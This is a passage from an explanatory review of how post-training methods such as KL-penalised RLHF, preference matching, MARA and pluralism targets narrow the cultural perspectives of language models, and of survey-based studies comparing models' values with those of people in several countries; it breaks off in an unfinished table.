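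Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one answer in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other. The reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more even. The researchers suggest that length may be responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one by one) and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If so, the finding is weaker evidence about viewpoints. A model can give any one long religious reply a tiny probability and still write religious replies often, because there are so many possible ones.

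Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a different term. The model now maximises

average of [r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The average of −log π(y | x) is the Shannon entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. By the same algebra as before, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). For the two replies, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, which restores the 60–40 split. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other term gives this result for every set of scores, apart from variants that leave the optimum unchanged. Their proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the optimum.

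The method failed when applied directly to language. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the entropy term rewards a model for spreading probability over them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, rose from about 7 to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

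They tested this version on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they sampled two answers and measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for the two answers and the reward model's. They then averaged the results across prompts, so a score of zero would mean a perfect match.

| Model | Method | Divergence from reward model | Perplexity | Entropy | Average length (tokens) |
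|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B | Preference matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B | Standard RLHF | 1.16 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B | Preference matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 229 |

The divergence fell by roughly 30% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but stayed far from zero. These were the best results from three reward scales tried on each model. At the other scales, the largest improvements ranged from 13% to 26%. Answers also became twice as long, and entropy fell, although the new term is meant to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the restricted version may concentrate the model on answers the starting model already favours. They did not measure which viewpoints the answers expressed.

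Even a perfect match would preserve proportions between texts, which can differ from proportions between views. If the secular reply could be phrased nine ways and the religious reply only one way, and each secular version scored ln 1.5 higher than the religious one, preference matching would produce secular replies 93% of the time.

### Why the optimum is usually concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same ratio to work out what the best possible model looks like at the settings developers choose. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one kind of output when several are good. They describe a KL weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to λ = 1,000. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 10⁴³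 times as likely as the other, so even a developer who solved the training problem perfectly would get a model with essentially one answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could give. Both this result and the previous one are correct, because an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is still possible even though no user will ever see it.

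Other penalties have the same weakness. An entropy bonus with a small weight produces enormous ratios, and preference matching avoids them only because its entropy term has a fixed weight of one relative to the scores. Some developers reverse the order of the two models in the KL divergence, hoping to cover more of the good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the resulting optimum, though different in form, can also be concentrated.

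When two answers have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimum as in the starting model, whatever the value of λ. This is common in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where software gives every correct solution a score of 1. It could also happen with an AI judge. If the judge gives full marks to every reply to the message about a loss that is kind and accurate, and the starting model writes 95% secular replies, then the ideal tuned model also writes 95% secular replies, however weak the penalty. The narrowness would come entirely from earlier training.

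If one answer starts out more likely and the other scores higher, λ determines which ends up more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case in which the two answers score 0.75 and 1.0, and the lower-scoring one starts out about 6.7 times as likely. The two become equally likely at λ = 7.6, and above that the higher-scoring answer is more likely.

Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the scores to make all good answers equally likely. The developer sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. In each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm picks the good answer z that the starting model finds most likely, and gives every good answer y the new score

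r(x, z) + (1/λ) × [log π₀(z | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

In the reweighting formula, the starting probability of y now cancels, so every good answer gets the same final probability. Answers below the threshold keep their old scores. If the starting model gives the secular reply 90% of the time and the religious one 10%, and both count as good, the optimal model gives each 50% of the time. At λ = 10, scoring the religious reply only 0.22 higher than the secular one produces this split.

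The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold falls between the two replies' original scores, the religious reply gets no adjustment and its share drops to about 0.2%. When the range of scores is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch, so a reply that only a minority likes could easily score below it. MARA also discards score differences among the replies that pass, including differences in quality.

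In a simple test, a small model was trained to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs produced a model that printed only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced a model that printed both numbers about equally often. The ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the starting proportions.

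A more realistic test trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, on chat prompts and evaluated it on creative questions with a second reward model. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the MARA row gives its better-performing version.

| Method | Score from second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
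| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA's answers were better and of more distinct kinds, but they scored no higher than the ordinary methods' answers on semantic diversity, which compares meanings. The ordinary methods barely reduced the number of distinct kinds, from 4.01 to 3.88. That drop is about half the standard error of either figure, so this experiment shows little sign of the extreme collapse in the formula.

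GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. In one task, the average number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but measures of broad structural variety did not improve. A model can therefore produce more distinct outputs without producing the additional kinds of output that cultural variety requires.

### Target proportions for perspectives

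Dierking and colleagues address this by controlling perspectives instead of individual texts. They assign every answer to a prompt to one perspective, and the developer writes down a pluralism target, q(s), which is the share of answers that should express perspective s. If p(s) is the share that the model actually produces, training maximises the usual objective J on the condition that

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

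where ε is the mismatch that the developer will tolerate. If the ordinary optimum already meets the condition, nothing changes.

Otherwise, the new optimum changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective. The distance between any model and the ordinary optimum is made up of the difference in how often perspectives appear and the differences in the relative probabilities of answers within each one. The target constrains only how often perspectives appear, so changing the relative probabilities within a perspective would move the model further from the ordinary optimum without helping to meet the target. If one religious reply was three times as likely as another before the correction, it still is afterwards. Training on the reward can therefore still improve religious replies even when the reward favours secular ones overall.

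In practice it is easier to subtract a penalty, (1/η) × KL(p ‖ q), than to enforce a strict limit. A smaller η makes the target more binding. If p₀(s) is the share of perspective s in the ordinary optimum, the new share is proportional to

p₀(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = λ / (λ + η)

This is a weighted geometric average of the ordinary optimum and the target. If the ordinary optimum is 98–2, the target is 60–40 and the weights are equal (η = λ, so a = 1/2), the ratio of secular to religious replies is the square root of 49 × 1.5, or about 8.6, a split of roughly 90–10. Religious replies become five times as common but remain far below the target. With a = 0.9, the split would be about 68–32.

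Dierking and colleagues prove that a perspective with a positive share in the target never vanishes, however large λ becomes, as long as η stays fixed. Its remaining share depends on η and on the highest score among each perspective's answers. If the best secular reply scores ln 1.5 above the best religious one and the target is 60–40, the secular share approaches 69% when η = 1 and 99% when η = 10. A loosely enforced target therefore does little in practice to protect the religious perspective.

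They developed stance-distribution matching to turn the theory into a training method. One AI judge identifies which prompts raise the disagreement, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing perspectives. The algorithm keeps a running count of recent answers and gives a bonus to those whose position is rarer than the target distribution requires.

The count pools all relevant prompts, which makes the target easier to estimate but weaker. A model could meet a 60–40 target by answering every message about bereavement in secular terms and every message about marriage in religious ones. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, since users rarely need a model to change its stance when they repeat the same request. But it doesn't guarantee any particular mix of secular and religious answers for a group of users who all ask about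 bereavement.

Dierking and colleagues ran a preliminary test using CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question contrasts the two sides of one of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They removed the answer options so that the model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had to reply in its own words. In each of two runs, a reward model favoured one side of one dimension while the pluralism target applied to another dimension.

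| Dimension with reward | Probability of the rewarded side | Dimension with target | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement versus care | 43% → 97% | Power distance | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence versus restraint | 82% → 91% | Individualism versus collectivism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The method moved answers towards the target without preventing the reward from working. On individualism, much of the gain came from a fall in neutral answers from 24% to 14%, while the target allowed none. Both targets were artificial distributions rather than the views of a real population, and the improvement was measured on the scale of an AI judge that also guided the training. Neither run tested the hardest case, where the reward model and the target conflict on the same dimension, such as when the reward model favours secular replies and the target protects religious ones.

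### From the optimum to real training

All these formulas describe the best possible model for one prompt at a time. Developers train a single network on many prompts and stop after a limited number of steps, and both practices can change the result.

Stopping training early can leave more variety than the optimum contains. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse, which the KL penalty only opposes, to the goal of maximising average reward. Under idealised conditions, the paper reports, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly during training. A simple version of such training multiplies each answer's probability at every step by exp(c × score), for a small constant c, and rescales the results. After T steps without any KL penalty, the result exactly matches the reweighting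 formula with λ = c × T. Longer training therefore has the same effect as a larger λ, which helps explain how developers can drop the penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did, without the immediate total collapse that an infinite λ would imply.

Xiao and colleagues point out, though, that early stopping reduces the bias without removing it. It does not steer the model towards the right proportions. If 60% of annotators prefer secular replies and the model starts out giving them 80% of the time, every training step moves it further from the annotators' split.

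Real training can also go further than the formula predicts, as it did in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation, for tasks where answers are either right or wrong. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of correct answers exactly. As λ grows, a small advantage in accuracy outweighs any difference in how close networks stay to the starting model, so training favours a network that gives one answer very reliably over one that gives several answers slightly less reliably. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

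*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead blames the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. The average runs over the model's own answers, so a good answer that the model has stopped writing contributes almost nothing to further training. A year earlier, GX-Chen and colleagues had argued that this intuition applies to models too simple to fit the target, and that a flexible model can reach a target with several peaks. The remedy depends on the cause. If the target is concentrated, a better training algorithm will only reach it more accurately, so developers must change the scores or the penalty. If the target is varied but training misses it, they need a different algorithm. The experiment with 1s and 2s suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation, because the ideal model would have kept both numbers in their starting proportions.

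Because all prompts share one network, training on some can also change the answers to others. In fine-tuning experiments, Dierking and colleagues found that training on some topics shifted answers on topics they had left out. At λ = 1,000, a simulated annotator majority of 75% led models to take the majority's side on 93% of questions, and a majority of 55% led them to do so on 70%. The 70% result is well short of total collapse, partly because the reward models trained on 55–45 data learned only tiny differences in score. So developers can use the reweighting formula to tell which way optimisation pushes a model, but not to forecast the proportions in the finished model.

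### Who sets the proportions

The remedies also target different proportions. Suppose the starting model writes 80% secular replies, annotators prefer the secular reply 60% of the time, and the developer wants 30% secular replies because most intended users are religious. With λ = 10, the optimum for each method is as follows.

| Method | Secular replies | What determines the proportions |
|---|---|---|
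| Standard RLHF | 99.6% | Scores, starting model and λ |
| Preference matching | 60% | The annotators' choices |
| MARA, if both replies count as good | 50% | The threshold, and the number of answers above it |
| Pluralism target, η = λ | 91% | A compromise between standard RLHF and the developer's target |
| Pluralism target, exact match | 30% | The developer's target |

Preference matching takes its target from the annotators, so it reproduces any flaws in the sample. If the people who compared the answers were mostly secular Americans, the method would apply their split of opinion to users everywhere. It would also treat random clicks as evidence of a minority view.

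The pluralism target lets a developer correct for an unrepresentative sample, but only by choosing the proportions directly. Dierking and colleagues leave how to choose them to future work. The developer must also decide which perspectives to list and which prompts the target should cover. Xiao and colleagues would match preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer, but people disagree about which prompts those are. For example, a devout user and an atheist may each think that their own answer to what happens after death is the only correct one.

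## How released models compare with the people they serve

Researchers first looked for cultural narrowness in released models by giving them opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionsQA, a test that compares models' answers to poll questions with those of different groups of people. The models' answers resembled those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people more than those of others. One of OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback, text-davinci-003, gave answers approving of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which left out the disagreement found even in groups that mostly approve of a president.

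Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. When they asked models how someone from a named country would answer, gaps between models and people remained, and some of the models' justifications were stereotypes. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between countries' opinions, although it also made models more capable in several languages.

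Newer studies still find that models' poll answers lean Western, but they have exposed two weaknesses in this approach. The polls do not cover what people want from a chatbot, and a model's answers can change with the wording of the question.

### A survey about chatbot replies

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) addressed the first weakness by asking people to choose between chatbot replies. The message about a loss, with its religious and secular answers, comes from their paper.

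The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each national population on age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with four short replies to each. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. The other three came from the same model when it was told to reflect different perspectives on a value dimension. The researchers selected one reply for each end of the dimension and one balanced reply.

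For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was either traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression values, the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. A pilot study with about 200 people per country had suggested that these two divide people the most. Pilot participants could describe a reply of their own if none of the replies offered suited them.

Each secular-rational choice counted as 1, each balanced choice as 0.5 and each traditional choice as 0. A participant's score was the average of these values. The other dimension was scored the same way. In every country, the scores centred on the balanced midpoint and spread widely in all directions.

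The five national distributions looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel had derived their dimensions from differences between countries, but the dimensions did not explain such differences for these prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday, non-political requests, whereas the WVS covers God, abortion and national pride. The survey found disagreement within each country, but it gives little support to the first claim in the case against averaging, that preferences between answers differ systematically by culture, at least for national cultures.

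How often people chose the default Llama reply did differ by country. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. One would expect this order if the model's ordinary style suited Americans best. But the non-English prompts and replies were professional translations from English, so translation may account for part of the gap.

### Twenty-one models in one corner

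Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and let them answer freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that participants had seen and judged which was more secular-rational and which was more self-expressive. Where the researchers had labelled replies by hand, GPT-4o matched their labels 80–84% of the time on secular-rational values and 88–91% of the time on self-expression.

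In English, all 21 models scored almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many models from different companies produce the same kind of output. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token more random, changed the wording but did not consistently widen the range of values.

The judge nearly always had to pick a side, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced reply counted as fully secular. The scores therefore show the direction of the lean better than its size.

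The lean was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, most models stayed in the same corner but scattered more. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. This difference is slight, much smaller than the contrast between prayer and counselling.

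The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. The researchers took the lowest score any model reached on each of the two dimensions, then calculated the percentage of people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with a model's answers.

Chance could also produce a figure of this size. About 14 of the 20 prompts each participant saw concerned the two dimensions, and the main analysis excludes those where the participant chose the default reply. That leaves an average American with five or six choices, or roughly three per dimension. If people picked at random among the three remaining replies, their scores would fall in all four corners, and about 40% would score at or above the midpoint on both dimensions. The models' scores vary much less because they average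 over all the prompts. Some of the variety among people may therefore be inconsistency in their own answers, which only repeated questions can detect.

The difference between the typical human choice and the typical model answer is harder to attribute to chance, but part of it depends on leaving out the default reply. The researchers excluded this reply because it usually resembled one of the two extremes, which gave that side two of the four options. When they put it back, people's choices also leaned towards self-expression, though many people in every country still favoured survival values. People remained evenly balanced between traditional and secular-rational values, so the models' secular lean is the clearer mismatch.

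The default reply's popularity also weakens the impression that models fail most people. In the United States, people chose it most of the time over three alternatives, including one written to be balanced. They may have liked its style or helpfulness more than its values. They were also judging replies to someone else's request, and might choose differently in their own conversations.

### Answers that annotators never see

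A model that leans one way can still learn other preferences if people's comparisons reveal them. Comparisons can do this only if the candidate answers differ in the relevant respect. Zhang and colleagues compare a lack of such answers to offering someone an apple or a banana when she wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

Developers usually show an annotator up to four candidate answers, sampled independently from one or more models. The researchers report that 60–80% of sets of four contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Averaged over models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

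If all four replies to the message about a loss are secular, a devout annotator's choice may show that she prefers short or warm replies, but it can't show whether she would prefer a religious one. Adding annotators or combining their votes more fairly would not help. The reward model learns only from differences between the replies in its training data, so it has to extrapolate to score a religious reply.

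The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The developer does this with a single instruction, asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". Each response is generated with the earlier ones in context, so it can differ from them. Four independent samples from GPT-4o in reply to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four replies together, one suggested working on the task for five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

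The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidate answers affect what a model can learn. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values between 1,500 people and 21 models, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. Zhang and colleagues consider it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. They prepared three sets of candidate answers to its prompts: PRISM's original answers, independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and negatively correlated samples from the same model. An AI judge then acted as an annotator who always prefers one kind of answer, such as the most traditional.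 The researchers trained models on the judge's choices and measured how often the same judge found the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's. A rate of 50% means that training had no effect.

The table gives the results for DPO on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Value that the judge preferred | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
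|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |

Sampling from 21 models instead of one barely helped, because the models share the same defaults. Negatively correlated sampling generally raised win rates from near chance to 70–90% across the fine-tuning methods. For secular-rational values, win rates reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original model's answers were already secular and left little room for change. Showing the model ten preferred answers in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning, and for survival values it failed even with negatively correlated samples.

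The researchers also tried the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. When they trained models towards traditional or survival values on the independent samples, the models tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, they lowered the optimisation pressure λ. For survival values, λ was 2.5 with independent samples and 10 or 20 with negatively correlated ones, so weaker optimisation may explain some of the difference between those runs. The DPO comparison does not have this problem.

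The judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of test comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors matter little here, because the question is whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. That is a fair defence of the negative result, because if a model cannot learn a preference from a perfectly consistent annotator using the usual candidates, it will hardly do better with a real one. The positive result is weaker, as they acknowledge. It covers only two dimensions and does not show that traditional people would like the answers of a model trained to match GPT-4o's idea of tradition.

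### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the sampling method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, from people. It differs from PRISM in several ways that matter for learning about disagreement.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Annotators in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
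| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | For whole conversations | For 44% of comparisons |

Both datasets record which annotator made each choice. Community Alignment has 67 comparisons from a typical annotator, so it gives a developer a better chance of finding patterns in one person's choices. The prompts with ten or more annotators also show how opinion divides on a single question.

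The annotators were less representative than the participants in the YouGov survey. Even those who annotated in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in English. In India, 69% were men. In the United States, 42% had at least some graduate education and only 8% had not studied beyond secondary school. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The balanced subsets correct for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education.

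A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the candidate replies, so annotators could choose only among the kinds of diversity it produces when asked. If its religious replies are stereotyped, devout annotators may reject them for that reason, and the data will understate the demand for religious answers.

### How stable a model's survey answers are

The second weakness of the early studies is that a questionnaire may not measure a model's values at all. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA in different formats. In one test they reversed the order of the answer options, and in another they asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. Neither change alters the meaning of a question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in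 people's answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

They also tested whether a few dimensions are enough to group countries by culture. When they grouped 65 countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of both human data and models' answers, so it is a reason for caution about small questionnaires in general.

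In a third test, they told models to answer as people from 15 countries would. Even with automatically optimised prompts, models were on average 1.94 times as far from people as people in different countries were from each other. Some of that distance probably comes from comparing averages with single answers. Each country's figures summarise many respondents, which pulls them towards the middle of the scale, whereas a model picks one option per question.

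Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked how much of the earlier picture survives once researchers measure the noise. They repeated a widely cited 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues, which had used ten survey questions to place five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers, with 30 versions of the instructions in three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also repeated one version with ten random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated

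noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across random seeds, σ_prompt is that across versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is that between the different models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5 3B.

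The Western lean remained after all this, at least on one dimension. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Under neutral instructions, the other ten were all in the self-expression half, though four of them were on the traditional side of the other dimension. Free answers to everyday prompts put nearly every model on the secular-rational side, so the two methods give similar results for self-expression but different results for tradition.

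The overall lean is solid even though 42% of the measurements fail a reliability test, because the test checks whether researchers can tell models from one another, not whether they can tell models from people. It divides the noise by how much the models differ from each other. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, that difference would be tiny and the ratio high, however far the models were from most of humanity. The formula also adds the two kinds of noise, which overstates their combined effect if they are independent. If each were 0.6 times the difference between models, the ratio would be 1.2, but the usual way of combining independent errors would give 0.85.

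Refusals cause a different problem, because models tend to refuse some of the questions that best separate cultures. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT 7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride. As developers train models to avoid contested topics, researchers lose the answers they most need to compare cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad found that rewording the question about God to get around AceGPT's refusals made it the least reliable of the ten questions.

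### Forced choices and free text

A questionnaire that forces a choice can also create a preference. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose repeatedly between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues later ran similar comparisons for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose neutral every time on a five-point scale that had one.

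Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers largely result from how researchers ask the questions. However, the neutral answers do not prove that the model is impartial. Post-training may have taught it to give neutral answers whenever it can, while leaving a leaning that would affect decisions it cannot avoid. Which result matters more depends on the use. A model that ranks job applicants has to favor some over others, while a chatbot giving advice can usually present several options.

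Their experiment with job applications shows that results can be unstable even when the task is more realistic. The models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences shifted when the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, and also when they told the models to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

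Researchers can check a new question format on people before using it on models. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of forced choices between everyday scenarios, compared 65 Vietnamese respondents' choices with their direct answers to the matching WVS questions. The choices and answers were significantly related for six of the ten values tested. The lack of a significant relationship for the other four may be due to poor scenarios or the small sample.

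Free-text answers aren't limited to fixed options, but someone still has to interpret them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) asked people and models to state the moral of a story across 14 language-culture pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini produced morals close in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' morals. However, the models' morals varied much less across languages than the human ones did and concentrated on a smaller set of widely shared values.

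This result helps explain how the default Llama reply could be so popular while models as a group are so uniform. A sensible, widely acceptable answer can win most of its comparisons with answers that reflect one person's outlook. If that kind of answer wins everywhere, readers in 14 cultures get much the same moral, even though each of them was satisfied with it. A study would need to measure both satisfaction and variety to detect this pattern.

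### The language of the prompt

Most of these tests were in English, and a model might fit local values better when people write to it in their own language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down the replies, then compared the share in favour of each position with results from the WVS and its European counterpart. The prompts never mentioned a country, so the language was the only clue to which one was meant.

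Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local values better in all four languages (English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese). Among three OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched local values less well. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. The best match was weak, with a correlation of about 0.4. The models' answers were also less consistent than human survey data, and consistency predicted how well a model matched local values better than language skill did.

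*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with 101 WVS questions in seven languages and 13 countries. It measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the distribution of local people's answers, and compared that with the distance for the model's ordinary English answer. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the model to local people's answers. Negative numbers mean it moved away.

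| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone changed the answers but barely brought them closer to those of the local population. For three of the four models, the most effective method was asking the model to predict what a local person would say. This reduced GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The remaining distance looks worse than it is, because a single answer cannot match a divided population. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the distance is 0.5 whichever answer the model gives.

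The gains came mainly on religion, gender roles and work, and the models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. Countries' reputations are also most familiar on religion and gender, so a model could improve by applying a stereotype that happens to be right on average. Two other studies suggest that models represent other cultures without much detail. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models portrayed different countries as similar, placing them near the middle of almost every dimension. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied agreement within ten countries and found that models often either produced no coherent consensus or greatly exaggerated the level of agreement.

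Language does affect tone in everyday use. Anthropic studied the values that its Claude models express in conversations and found the most warmth in Arabic and Hindi and the most rigour in English and Russian. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports that the data came from more than 300,000 anonymised conversations in 20 languages during two weeks of May 2026. But The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the study's four axes capture only about 15% of the remaining variation in expressed values. A warmer reply in Hindi also may not share the outlook of Hindi speakers, since it could offer the same secular advice more politely.

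On average, GPT-5.4's predictions of what local people would say were closer to local opinion than its ordinary answers were. Llama could write traditional replies when asked for variety, but seldom did so otherwise. In both cases the model had learned about views that its default answers left out. Post-training could produce this pattern by changing how often a model expresses a view without removing its knowledge of it. So could training the base model on text that describes many cultures but was written mostly by secular Westerners. Only a comparison of the same model before and after each stage of training can separate the two explanations.

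## Which stages of post-training narrow a model

Comparing a model across training stages requires checkpoints, which are copies saved at the end of each stage. Most companies publish only the finished model, and some also publish the base model. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the checkpoints in between, so most of what outsiders know about which stages narrow a model comes from its models. If a model narrows during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before anyone has compared two of its answers, pooling those comparisons can't be the cause.

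### Countries chosen as examples

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models open questions about culture without naming a place. For example, they asked what values shape family life "in region/place", with instructions to be brief and choose the place. The English set has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from folklore to trade. GPT-4o-mini then listed the countries mentioned in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of these lists by hand, and 98% were right.

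Their main measure is an evenness score, which is the entropy of the countries mentioned divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of countries. It equals 1 if a model mentions all its countries equally often and approaches 0 if the model nearly always mentions the same one.

Across eight pairs of base and finished models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, average evenness fell from 0.73 to 0.65, meaning that the finished models' mentions were more concentrated on a few countries. Evenness fell in every pair except Gemma-2-9B, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.71. The finished models also named more countries on average (149, against 116 for the base models), and only the two larger Qwen2.5 models named fewer than their base versions.

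The Allen Institute's models show when this happens.

| Model | Evenness: base | After SFT | Finished | Countries named: base | After SFT | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
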